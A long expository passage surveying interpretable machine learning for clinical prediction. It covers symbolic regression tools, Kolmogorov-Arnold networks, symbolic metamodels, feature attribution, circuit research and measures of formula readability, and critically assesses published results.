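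La Cava and colleagues also tried FEAT on 25 diagnoses in intensive care, with 35,621 patients for training and 6,281 for testing. FEAT formulas with up to ten terms averaged an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for logistic formulas of the same length and 0.77 for a neural network that used measurements over time. Allowing 100 terms raised FEAT's AUC to 0.74, but the team doubts that anyone could grasp such a formula intuitively.

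### Brush and two hospital scores

Clinical scores often add points when a patient's pulse or breathing rate passes a set value. Formulas made only of arithmetic approximate such jumps poorly. Imai Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, present Brush, a program that also allows decision-tree splits in its formulas. Part of a formula can then be "if the breathing rate is above 20, use this expression, otherwise use that one".

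Imai Aldeia and colleagues used Brush, a symbolic regression tool, to work out the formulas behind two existing scores, the Modified Early Warning Score and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score. They gave it patients' total scores and the vital signs and demographic details that staff had recorded on arrival for 10,000 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They report that the resulting models reflect the inputs and logic of the original scores.

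The test is useful because anyone can look up the right answer. But it is easier than predicting illness, because a patient's score follows exactly from the measurements, while cardiac arrest depends partly on chance. Brush may be good at recovering rules that people have already written but still produce poor ones where no rule exists.

### Thirteen learned cut-offs

Deng, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators*, a study they first released in 2025, handle jumps with a "gate". For a measurement x, it is

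gate(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

where b is the cut-off and a sets how sharply the gate opens. With b = 2 and a = 10, the gate is 0.007 at a lactate of 1.5 and 0.993 at 2.5, so it behaves almost like a switch. The program adjusts a and b during the search, then converts b into ordinary units such as mmHg. A doctor can compare the result with a guideline.

Deng and colleagues used intensive-care records from one hospital (MIMIC-IV) and from many (eICU), along with NHANES, an American health survey. They ran the search ten times on each dataset and took the median cut-off for every measurement that had a guideline value:

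| Data | Measurement | Learned | Guideline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | 99.0 | 100 | 1% |
| NHANES | Waist (cm) | 92.7 | 88 | 5% |
| MIMIC-IV | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 69.9 | 65 | 8% |
| NHANES | Body mass index | 27.2 | 25 | 9% |
| eICU | Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.32 | 1.5 | 12% |
| eICU | Breaths per minute | 20.5 | 24 | 15% |
| eICU | Oxygen saturation (%) | 76 | 92 | 17% |
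| eICU | Heart rate | 79.9 | 100 | 20.1% |
| eICU | Lactate (mmol/L) | 2.52 | 2.0 | 26% |
| MIMIC-IV | Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.71 | 1.2 | 42% |
| eICU | Glasgow Coma Scale | 12.9 | 8 | 61% |
| NHANES | Triglycerides (mg/dL) | 29.9 | 150 | 80% |
| MIMIC-IV | Lactate (mmol/L) | 4.72 | 2.0 | 136% |

Four of the 13 cut-offs fell within 10% of the guideline and seven within 20%, but these percentages are a poor guide to clinical importance. An oxygen saturation of 76% is within 20% of 92%, although a patient at 76% is in serious danger. A fever threshold of 41 °C would be within 10% of 38 °C.

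The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the formulas predicted composite risk scores derived from the same measurements, not deaths or heart attacks. Deng and colleagues observe that the close matches were concentrated in data where the guideline values seem to reflect how the task was set up. A result of 99 for glucose, for example, may simply approximate a value used to calculate the score.

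The paper suggests a clinical reading for most of the learned cut-offs that miss the guideline value. The guideline cut-off for lactate picks out 77% of the high-risk patients in MIMIC-IV and wrongly flags 18% of the others. The learned cut-off of 4.7 picks out 18% and wrongly flags 2%, so the paper treats it as an alarm for the most extreme cases. On the coma scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully awake), the learned cut-off is about 13, which the paper treats as an early warning. Both readings are possible, but almost any miss could be explained this way, because a cut-off more severe than the guideline can be called an extreme-risk alarm and a milder one an early warning.

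The triglyceride cut-off is rejected because it would flag 99% of the high-risk people in the survey and 95% of everyone else, so it barely distinguishes the two groups. A reviewer can find this out in minutes because the cut-off is a visible number, which is an advantage over a network.

A clinician should probably treat the other misses as questions for further study, not as reasons to change a guideline. The lactate figure is the median of runs whose middle half ranged from 2.23 to 5.31, so some runs landed close to the guideline and others far from it. A gate's cut-off is also not a rule for using lactate alone, because the gate works together with the other terms in its formula, which may already account for mildly raised lactate. And the search may pick up hospital habits as readily as biology. In the 2025 version, Deng and colleagues warn that it may reproduce patterns in the records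 "without distinguishing bias from physiology".

A formula with visible cut-offs can still be hard to read as a whole. Deng and colleagues chose one example to present from 100 candidates for each dataset, giving priority to clinical interpretability. The models that did best in cross-validation had 9 to 12 nested gates. Even the chosen eICU formula raises an expression containing the lactate gate to a power that depends on heart rate and creatinine. A doctor could check the lactate cut-off of 3.4 without understanding what that power means.

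These formulas were less accurate than those of other symbolic regression programs. On average they explained 82% of the variation in the MIMIC-IV score, 72% in eICU and 71% in the survey, while those from the best other program on each dataset explained 95%, 90% and 85%. The gates probably did not cause this gap, since the same program did worse without them on two of the three datasets.

Deng and colleagues compared the gated formulas with two other readable methods at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, but did not report a comparison with a neural network or random forest. Explainable boosting machines, the additive models from the previous section, were almost perfect, with AUCs of at least 0.996 on all three datasets. In MIMIC-IV, the gated formulas had an AUC of 0.93, against 0.86 for AutoScore, a program that builds points scores. But the same article also reports an AUC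 of 0.84 for the gated formulas on that task with the same search budget, and for eICU it reports both 0.88 and 0.52, the latter close to guessing. Until these differences are explained, the comparison with AutoScore deserves little weight.

### Benchmark results

SRBench is the main benchmark for symbolic regression. *Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) updated it to cover 25 programs and 24 datasets, with 30 runs of each program on each dataset. No program did best on every dataset. Brush was among the most accurate on the 12 general prediction problems, even though the team could not tune its settings as they did for most of its rivals. Most of the top programs fit the constants in their formulas to the data. On a sleep apnoea dataset, the most accurate program produced a larger formula than an only slightly less accurate rival.

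The ranking is optimistic because it uses each program's best result on the test data from 30 runs. A hospital could run a program 30 times, but it would not know which equation would do best on next year's patients.

The other 12 datasets come mostly from physics and astronomy, where the accepted equation is usually known. Only one program recovered one of these equations, a law relating the brightness of certain stars to the period of their pulsations. For Kepler's data on six planets, the closest formula to the accepted law was

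period = 1.98 × tanh(0.66 × distance − 0.56) + 0.78

with both quantities in standardised units. It fits the six planets almost perfectly. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the predicted period can never exceed 2.76, however far a planet is from the sun. Kepler's law has no such ceiling. A clinical formula could go wrong in the same way for patients who are much sicker than those in the training data, though a reader who knows the shape of tanh could see the problem coming.

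Cava Lab, La Cava's research group, states in *Intelligible Predictive Models* that symbolic regression matches or beats black boxes on many tasks while producing simpler expressions, and cites tests on hundreds of regression problems. The original SRBench compared the two kinds of model, but half of its general prediction problems were variations on a single family of datasets, which biased the results. The newer version limits that family to a quarter but does not include black boxes. La Cava and colleagues' clinical results suggest a more modest claim, that short formulas can match black boxes on easy tasks but fall behind on some difficult ones.

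### Potentially interpretable

Virgolin and Pissis write only that these models "have the potential to be accurate and human-interpretable at the same time". La Cava and colleagues concede that limiting a formula's size and operations does not guarantee that doctors will find it intuitive. They suggest rounder cut-offs, such as 130 mmHg instead of 128.6. SRBench measures a formula's size but not how readable people find it. In the Covid-19 study described later, an expert rated the equations.

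None of these clinical studies reports a test in which doctors used the equations, or a hospital that has adopted one. La Cava and colleagues say the hypertension formula needs more refinement and validation before use, and Deng and colleagues do not claim that theirs are ready for patients. Cava Lab also says such methods need more study in routine care. The group has continued to work on resistant hypertension, and its *Interpretable Prediction Models* lists a 2025 paper that uses large language models to learn definitions of the condition.

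La Cava and colleagues expect that doctors who can read a formula will "corroborate or second-guess" its predictions. A good test would be to show doctors the six terms and a set of charts that includes some of the patients with heart failure, then count how many of the false alarms the doctors catch.

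## Neural networks rewritten as formulas, or read as they are

Symbolic regression usually looks for a formula directly in the data. Researchers can also train a neural network and then extract a formula from it, hoping to keep the network's accuracy and gain an equation that people can check. Others leave the network as it is and study how it computes its outputs.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

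In an ordinary network, such as the 65-parameter one for age and lactate, the hidden units all apply the same fixed curve. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, instead has a curve on each connection between units. Training shapes each curve separately, and the units only add up the results. The curves are usually splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly.

The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n inputs on a bounded region can be written as

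f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where p runs from 1 to n, q runs from 0 to 2n, and every φ and Φ is a function of a single number. Addition is the only step that combines inputs. Even a product can take this form: age × lactate equals exp(ln(age) + ln(lactate)), so a KAN could learn two logarithms, add them and apply an exponential. For a patient aged 70 with a lactate of 4, this gives 280. The theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist, but they may not be simple ones.

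A reader can plot each curve in a KAN, as in an additive model. The horizontal axis in an additive model is always an input such as age, but in the later layers of a KAN it is a sum of other curves' outputs, which rarely has a meaning of its own.

To turn a KAN into a formula, a program first removes the connections that contribute little. It then stretches and shifts functions from a library, such as the sine, the square and the logarithm, to fit each remaining connection's curve. It keeps the best match for each curve, usually measured by R², and combines the chosen functions into one expression. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a flat line at the curve's average.

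*CoxKAN* (2024) applies this to patient survival. The standard Cox model estimates how far a patient's risk of dying at any moment lies above or below a baseline, using a weighted sum of inputs. According to *SurvKAN* (2026), a paper on survival models, CoxKAN replaces that sum with a KAN, prunes it and extracts a formula. CoxKAN reportedly outperformed the Cox model and at least matched a comparable ordinary network.

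### One conversion from start to finish

Fronzi, Stampfl and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Thermoelectric Materials Design with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, describe in unusual detail how they converted a neural network into a formula. Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity. One property the team predicted was the band gap, roughly the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. They used 15,000 crystal structures and held back a fifth for testing.

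The KAN explained 96.8% of the variation in band gaps on the test set, against 95.6% for an ordinary network. It explained less of the variation in a second property, the voltage a material produces per degree of temperature difference, at 85.1% against 89.5%. At this stage the KAN had 50,276 parameters, about twice as many as the ordinary network. Removing weak connections changed the share of variation explained by no more than 2 percentage points.

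For the named functions, Fronzi and colleagues set a threshold of R² = 0.9, which they call the best trade-off between interpretability and reliability. This is a loose standard, because at an R² of 0.9 the typical gap between the function and the curve is √0.1, or about 32%, of the curve's standard deviation. Even so, 6 of the 48 functions they list for the band gap and 15 of the 48 for the voltage don't reach it.

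To get something compact, they kept two of the 128 inputs and two of the 16 hidden units. The resulting formula for the band gap is

cos(S) + sin(S)

where S is a weighted sum of 32 fitted functions, 16 for each input. The cosine stands in for a curve that it matches with an R² of only 0.59. The formula also departs from the network's structure. In the network, each hidden unit adds up its own set of curves, one from each input, while the formula feeds the same S into both units.

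Fronzi and colleagues use the formula to map how the two inputs act together, but do not report how accurately it predicts band gaps. The loss of 0.02 therefore includes the effect of pruning but not of conversion to a formula. A chemist would struggle to use the formula because its two inputs are unnamed numbers that another neural network computes from the crystal structure. A clinical formula with inputs such as age would avoid that problem, but it could still fit the network's curves badly.

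### Making the conversion more stable

A conversion can fail even when every function fits its curve well. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, point out that several functions often fit the same curve about equally well, so a different random start can change which one is chosen. For example, sin(x) and tanh(x) differ by less than 0.02 between −0.5 and 0.5, but at x = 3 the sine has fallen to 0.14 while tanh has levelled off near 1. If x were a drug dose, the sine formula would predict that the effect fades at high doses, and the tanh formula that it persists.

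Fitting each curve separately also does not account for how later curves change the errors. In the KAN that multiplies age by lactate, an error of 0.1 in the sum of the logarithms raises the product from 280 to 309, because the last curve is an exponential.

Sovrano and colleagues therefore test each candidate inside the whole network. Their program starts with the most influential connection that still has a spline and tries each of the 25 functions in the library, such as a sine, in its place. For each function, it retrains the network for 100 steps, records the error and undoes the change. It then keeps the function with the lowest error and moves to the next connection.

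They tried this on ten physics formulas with known answers, varying the network's size and training settings. On one formula, the median error fell by 99.8%, from 0.0992 to 0.000248. On another, the best method improved on the standard conversion by only 14%. On three of the ten, the lowest error still came from fitting curves separately, in a KAN with a different kind of curve.

Another approach is to choose the functions during training. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), Bagrow and Bongard give each connection a mixture of named functions and a spline, and training removes the terms that do not improve the fit enough to justify their extra parameters. They also measured the share of a network's active curves that a single named function could match with an R² of at least 0.99. Across four real datasets, this share was only 3% to 26% for ordinary KANs, compared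 with 25% to 82% for theirs.

On a dataset on concrete strength, their method cut the number of active curves from 448 to 61, while R² fell from 0.915 to 0.894. The smaller network was less accurate overall, but its predictions about ageing were more plausible. Concrete normally gets stronger as it cures, yet the ordinary KAN predicted a clear loss of strength at some age for 64% of recipes, compared with 9% for the smaller network. Bagrow and Bongard found this by changing the age and running the models again, a check that requires no formula and works on any network.

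Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, go further and reduce every unit to one named function. They warn that an ordinary deep KAN, written out as a formula, can be as opaque as any other network. Bagrow and Bongard also concede that a network's formula can be cumbersome even when each of its curves matches a short expression.

*Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports that a KAN recovered the constants of a particle-physics formula from noisy data more consistently than ordinary least squares did. But the researchers fixed the form of the formula before making that comparison, so the more stable constants do not solve the problem of choosing the functions.

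### Symbolic metamodels

A symbolic metamodel is a formula fitted to a finished model of any kind. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, need only be able to enter inputs and see the outputs. They rescale every input to lie between 0 and 1, query the black box f at random points, and look for the formula g that minimises

∫ (g(x) − f(x))² dx

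This expression does not include patients' actual outcomes, so the formula is fitted to imitate the black box, including its mistakes. The integral also weights every combination of inputs equally, so a formula may fit well on average but badly in the small region where most patients lie.

The search uses Meijer G-functions, a family of functions with adjustable parameters. One setting gives e^(−x), another gives log(1 + x), and the settings in between give less familiar functions. Because the parameters vary continuously, a program can improve the formula in small steps, as when training a network, instead of mutating it at random. Alaa and van der Schaar add up one function for each input and one for each product of two inputs, so the result resembles an additive model with pairwise terms.

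Most settings in the original method do not correspond to any function that a doctor would recognise. After training, the method searches nearby settings for a familiar function and, if it finds none, uses a polynomial. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) considers it very unlikely that training will end on an interpretable function, and builds its formulas from simple functions instead.

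Polynomials can be very inaccurate outside the range where they were fitted. In one of Alaa and van der Schaar's tests, the formula −x³ + 2.5(x² − x) + 1 approximated e^(−3x) with an R² of 0.995 for x between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the polynomial gives −2, while the true value is about 0.002.

In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019), Alaa and van der Schaar used data from 2,000 breast cancer patients in the UK as a medical example. A boosted-tree model predicted death within five years from five inputs, with an AUC of 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, a risk equation already in clinical use. They then converted the trees into an equation, noting that some clinical guidelines require one, and argued that doctors could use the more accurate model in this form. But 0.833 is the AUC of the trees, so the equation's accuracy needs to be tested separately. The NeurIPS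 meta-review listed the limited evaluation and the justification for calling the models interpretable as main shortcomings.

#### Why a classifier has no unique formula

Suppose a network flags patients when 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate is above 5. Raising e to the power of that sum and flagging patients when the result is above e⁵, about 148, picks out the same patients. So does any other transformation that keeps patients in the same order, once the cut-off is adjusted. We therefore can't tell from the network's decisions alone which version it computes.

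*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) treats all these versions as equivalent and looks for a readable one. The method compares how strongly the output responds to each input. In every version, a year of age has 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08 times the effect of a unit of lactate. A formula that reproduces these ratios everywhere depends on the same underlying quantity as the network.

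A doctor can learn from this what the decision depends on, but not how large a patient's risk is, because the equivalent formulas give different numbers. Wetzel's proof also requires inputs to vary continuously over a connected region. Medical records often don't meet this requirement because they contain categories such as sex or type of chest pain.

### An explanation or a replacement

If a hospital keeps using the network and shows doctors the extracted formula, the formula is a post-hoc explanation. Rudin's objection then applies, since the formula may reproduce the network's outputs while relying on different inputs. If the hospital replaces the network with the formula, the formula has to predict well but no longer has to match the network.

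A formula can perform quite differently as a replacement for a network than as an explanation of it. Suppose the network is right for 80% of patients, and the formula gives the same yes-or-no answer for 95% of them. If the formula replaced the network, it could be right for anywhere from 75% to 85% of patients. As an explanation, it would support the opposite decision for one patient in 20. Staff can find those patients by running both models, but this won't reveal the patients for whom the formula gives the same answer as the network for a different reason.

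This gap disappears when training leaves only named functions, because the formula is then the network itself. All 30 networks that Bagrow and Bongard trained with their method on power-plant data ended up without splines. Training such a network is another way of doing symbolic regression, and a hospital should judge the result by the accuracy and length of its formula.

### Feature attribution

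Feature attribution leaves the network unchanged and estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a simple formula to the network's predictions for inputs similar to a single case. SHAP, another, starts from a baseline prediction, adds the inputs one at a time, and averages each input's effect on the prediction over every possible order. For images, similar methods map the pixels that mattered most. Such a map can expose a crude error, like a chest X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" printed on the image.

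But the contributions do not show how inputs interact. Suppose model A adds 1 to the log-odds only if a patient is old and has high lactate, while model B adds 0.5 for old age and 0.5 for high lactate. When a patient with both is compared to one with neither, SHAP assigns 0.5 to each input in either model. Yet lowering the first patient's lactate would reduce the log-odds by 1 in model A and by 0.5 in model B. Alaa and van der Schaar make the same criticism of LIME and argue that a formula would show the interaction.

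Attributions can also be unstable. Sovrano and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP results can depend on sampling and other technical choices. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones. Some saliency methods still produced similar-looking maps, which evidently depended little on what the networks had learned.

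A dishonest developer can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier from ProPublica's COMPAS data that used race for realistic cases and an irrelevant input for artificial ones. LIME's explanations pointed to the irrelevant input, which would have misled a defendant about the role of race, the subject of ProPublica's investigation.

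### Circuits and sparse networks

Circuit research tries to find the steps inside a network that produce an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". The researchers found activity inside the model corresponding to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested a different symptom.

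This is better evidence than an attribution score, because the researchers intervened in the network and saw the answer change. A doctor can also assess the diagnosis. But the researchers traced the steps using a simpler substitute model, so their account is partly an approximation. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Developers can also make a network easier to trace by training it with most of its weights set to zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). One of their small language models had to close a string in computer code with the matching quotation mark. The researchers found a handful of components that detect the opening mark, classify it as single or double, and copy the type to the end. The model could still do the task with everything else disabled.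 The researchers do not yet know how to scale the approach to large models while keeping the circuits readable.

### What a person affected by a decision can learn

The most reliable way to learn how a network's prediction for one person depends on an input is often to change that input and run the network again. A doctor can enter a lactate of 3 instead of 4 and see exactly how the predicted risk changes. COMPAS's owner could have corrected the wrong answer in Glenn Rodríguez's questionnaire and given the parole board the new score without publishing anything. The recalculation is as exact for a network as for an equation, though Rodríguez would have depended on the company to do it.

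Attribution can suggest which inputs to vary. *Construction of a diagnostic model for temporal lobe epilepsy* uses a KAN to estimate which genes count for or against a diagnosis in a particular sample. A doctor could investigate those genes, but a gene can contribute heavily to the prediction without causing the disease.

Rerunning the model helps less when nobody suspects a particular input. A defence lawyer reading the three CORELS rules sees at once that they treat men and women differently. With a network, the lawyer would have to think to check whether sex affects the result, and each test would cover only one combination of the other inputs. Circuit research might eventually expose such a rule without anyone guessing it first. So far its clearest results come from language models given selected prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter is too low for a court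 or hospital that owes an explanation in every case.

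## Covid-19 forecasts: an expert rates the equations

Studies of symbolic regression usually assume that short equations are readable, without asking anyone to read them. *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, a 2022 competition held by the organisers of the SRBench benchmark. The competing programs had to produce equations that forecast Covid-19 in New York State, and an infectious-disease expert rated how much she trusted the equations.

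### Fourteen days ahead

The data covered August 2020 to the end of April 2022 and included daily numbers of cases, hospitalisations and deaths, along with vaccinations, mask mandates and school closures. Each equation had to predict one of the three counts 14 days ahead from the previous two weeks. It could use the number on any of those days, the change between that day and the present, and the total so far.

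Every program ran ten times on each count, and the organisers passed one of the ten equations to the expert, Maimuna Majumder of Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School. She rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust. For three numbers a, b and c, that is

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

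and one low number pulls it down sharply. The published scores cannot come from the raw values, because accuracy was R², which never exceeds 1, and the simplicity score is negative for any equation with more than one part. The organisers presumably turned each measure into a rank first, as they did elsewhere in the competition, with 8 for the best of the eight programs. A program with ranks of 8, 8 and 1 would then score only 2.4, while one with 6, 6 and 5 would score 5.6.

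A program called uDSR, which combines genetic programming with a neural network that guides the search, won with 5.75. QLattice came second with 5.21 and GeneticEngine third with 4.99. The lowest score was 2.72. De Franca and colleagues describe the winner's equation as a "comparably simple, plausible linear model with one interaction". An interaction is a product of two inputs, so an equation of this kind looks like

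forecast = a + b × x + c × z + d × x × z

where x and z might be recent deaths and recent hospitalisations. One extra unit of x adds b + d × z to the forecast, so its effect depends on z. This is barely more complicated than the invented formula for age and lactate. A statistician could have fitted it with ordinary regression once someone had picked the inputs.

### What the trust ratings measured

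An earlier account of the competition, *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), states that the organisers assessed interpretability "by using a domain expert to judge the trustworthiness of candidate models". But people can trust a model they cannot read if its forecasts follow the data. Majumder saw each equation alongside the program's name, the accuracy and simplicity scores, and two plots of predicted against actual numbers. Her ratings may reflect the plots more than the equation. Accuracy and simplicity may also have counted twice, directly and through her ratings.

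No black-box model went through the same process, so a neural network with equally good plots might have earned the same ratings. Showing the same plots with and without the equation would have been a better test.

Only one expert rated the equations, also, and SRBench lists her among the organisers. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that such an expert must first decide what "interpretable" means to her, and that comparing every pair of models would take too long. Another epidemiologist might have ranked the programs differently.

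The test was easier than forecasting during a real epidemic. Five-week blocks of training data alternated with three-week blocks of test data, so the programs had data from both before and after most of the weeks they were predicting. The organisers also chose the equation that did best on the test data from each program's ten, although the SRBench competition rules had specified the one with median accuracy.

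### When the shorter formula is harder to read

The simplicity score was −log₅(s), where s is the number of parts in the equation after algebraic simplification. An equation with 5 parts scores −1 and one with 25 scores −2. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this score. The formula f(x) + h(x) × g(x) can be easier to reason about than f(g(h(x))), even though it has eight parts and the other has four.

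Suppose f is the sine, g the exponential and h the square root. The short formula is then sin(e^√x). Between x = 36 and x = 37 it completes more than five full waves, which few readers would guess. The longer formula, sin(x) + √x × e^x, is a steadily growing term plus an oscillation between −1 and 1.

Benchmarks still count a formula's parts because a computer can do it instantly, but even the count can be wrong. *SymbolicArena* (2026), a benchmark with 664 tasks, counts operations in the file that stores each formula. The expression 0.3x × sin(2πx) has four operations, few enough for the "simple" group, but it is placed in the "moderate" group because the file also contains three comparisons, which are added to the count.

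*Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) proposes another measure, based on the mathematical symbols in a formula. It worked best when the true formula was simple, but on the most complex problems the search failed to find models that fitted well. *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity* (2026) examines numerical stability and finds that many concise formulas from symbolic regression greatly magnify rounding errors, while real physical equations usually do not. For example, changing x from 100 to 100.001 shifts sin(e^√x) by about a sixth of a full wave.

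### A formula for readability

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues based their measure on people's answers. Their survey for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, which asked people to work out the output and behaviour of formulas, drew 334 responses of eight questions each. They multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted a linear formula to the result as a percentage:

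readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots, are all those except +, −, × and ÷. A nesting applies one non-arithmetic operation directly to the result of another.

The formula f(g(h(x))) has a readability score of about 58, based on a size of 4, three operations, all non-arithmetic, and two nestings. The formula f(x) + h(x) × g(x) has a size of 8 and five operations, three of them non-arithmetic, but no nestings, and it scores about 65. Of the two medical formulas from earlier sections, the invented one for age and lactate scores about 75, while Chen and colleagues' heart-disease formula, with 32 parts and five sines, scores at most 47.

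When Virgolin and colleagues searched for formulas using this score instead of formula size, the formulas they found were as accurate or more accurate at comparable points in the trade-off between accuracy and readability. But the score explained only about 55% of the variation in survey answers held back from the fitting. The team recruited respondents through university departments, Twitter and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics, so many were probably more comfortable with formulas than the average nurse or parole commissioner. The variables in the survey also had no meaning, so the score would not change if the lactate coefficient had the wrong sign.

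### Learning one user's preferences

A single score for everyone also doesn't account for differences between readers. Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, studied a system that adapts to one person. During the search, the user repeatedly sees two formulas and picks the more interpretable one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the search favours formulas that the network rates highly.

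With simulated users, different ideas of interpretability usually led to formulas of different accuracy, so meeting some people's preferences may reduce accuracy more than meeting others'. In the test with real users, 42 computer science and engineering students at the University of Trieste used the system for about ten minutes on each of two datasets. They then compared its formulas with equally accurate ones from a search that had used either size or the survey-based score, without knowing which was which. On average, they preferred the formulas that the system had not personalised.

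Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the students gave too little feedback. They made barely 50 choices per dataset, and the network still mispredicted many of them. In an earlier study of the system, users had made about 100 choices and tended to prefer the personalised formulas, though that version also gave the network simpler descriptions of the formulas. A doctor might well answer 100 questions to get a formula she will use for years. It is less obvious whose preferences the system should learn for a recidivism score, since the judge, the defendant and the defence lawyer all need to read the formula.

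### Measuring what a reader wants to do

In *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) estimate how hard it is to work out from an equation how the output changes when one input changes. This is easy for the lactate formula, where an extra unit always has the same effect on the log-odds. For an equation like the winning Covid forecast, which multiplies two inputs, the reader also needs the value of the other input. In the heart-disease formula, the effect of cholesterol depends on every other input, because the whole expression is inside two sines.

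Kacprzyk and van der Schaar had earlier proposed a kind of model that makes this task easier. In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (Kacprzyk and van der Schaar, 2024), a formula can contain curves fitted to the data, which the reader looks at on a graph, as in an additive model. Two rules are meant to keep such a formula transparent:

1. Applying a curve to a transparent expression gives a transparent expression.
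2. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two transparent expressions gives a transparent expression, provided they have no variable in common.

Together, the rules imply that each variable appears at most once. Even with this limit, 86 of 100 equations in a standard physics collection can take this form.

By these rules f(g(h(x))) is transparent, because applying the three functions in sequence gives a single curve that anyone can plot. The formula f(x) + h(x) × g(x) breaks the second rule as written because it uses x three times, although a single curve could replace it too. The survey-based score implies the opposite ranking. The disagreement makes sense if the score describes a reader working in her head and the rules describe one with a graph. Still, the graph of sin(e^√x) soon becomes too dense to read, and Kacprzyk and van der Schaar concede that some curves may be hard to interpret.

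Their most convincing example is a physics problem. Given a mass m of water or ice that starts between −100 and 0 °C, the model must predict its temperature after someone adds an amount of energy E. Ordinary symbolic regression reached an R² of 0.867 with a 40-part equation full of nested cosines and exponentials. An additive model reached 0.758. The new method reached 0.999 with

temperature = s₁(E/m + s₂(starting temperature))

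where s₁ and s₂ are curves. The curve s₂ is nearly a straight line. The curve s₁ rises to 0 °C, stays flat while the ice melts, rises to 100 °C, stays flat again while the water boils, and then continues upwards. The length of the first flat stretch implies that melting a gram of ice takes 78.9 calories, close to the true 79.7. A reader who knows some physics can check all this from the graph, but could get none of it from the 40-part equation. Medical data rarely have such a clean structure, and the search is slow, so the method may be harder to apply to patient records.

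### Outside the training range

Supporters of equations often claim that they extrapolate well, meaning that they still work for inputs beyond the range of the training data. De Franca and colleagues cite a study of plastic extrusion in which equations did this better than boosted trees and neural networks. Their competition included a test of extrapolation, using the function

f(x) = erf(0.22x) + 0.17 × sin(5.5x)

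where erf is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The programs received noisy data for x between −15 and 15, and the organisers tested the equations on values up to 40.

Most equations did badly, often with a negative R², which is worse than always predicting the average. But R² is a harsh measure here because the S-shaped curve is flat beyond x = 15, so the only variation left is the small ripple from the sine. An equation that levelled off at 0.9 instead of 1 and missed the ripple would have an R² of about −0.7, though its error would never exceed 0.27. Some failures were more serious. For example, at the middle noise level, an equation from uDSR, the winner on the Covid data, matched part of the training range and then moved far away from the true curve.

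The test included no neural network or boosted-tree model, so equations may still extrapolate better than black boxes in general. But the result is a reason for caution about the Covid forecasts. If an equation multiplies two inputs, doubling both quadruples that term, and a new wave could easily be twice as large as any in the training data.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *No Equations Needed*, provide a medical example. They modelled how the concentration of a drug in the blood rises and falls after a dose. SINDy, a widely used program, looked for an equation for the rate of change, built as a weighted sum of terms from a fixed list. They compared it with their own model, Semantic ODE, which does not use an equation of this kind:

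| Model | Error within the training period | Error after it |
|---|---|---|
| Equation with 1 term | 0.222 | 0.024 |
| Equation with up to 2 terms | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| Equation with up to 5 terms | 0.101 | 16.9 |
| Equation with up to 10 terms | 0.029 | 18.7 |
| Equation with up to 15 terms | 0.020 | 77.6 |
| Semantic ODE | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Semantic ODE after editing | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The one-term equation sets the rate of change to −3.06 × concentration × time. Its predicted concentration can only fall towards zero, as a drug's concentration eventually does, so it extrapolates well but misses the initial rise. The 15-term equation fits the rise, but its later predictions are badly wrong. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar argue that equations of this length may be no more interpretable than a black box, so a reader would probably not foresee this failure.

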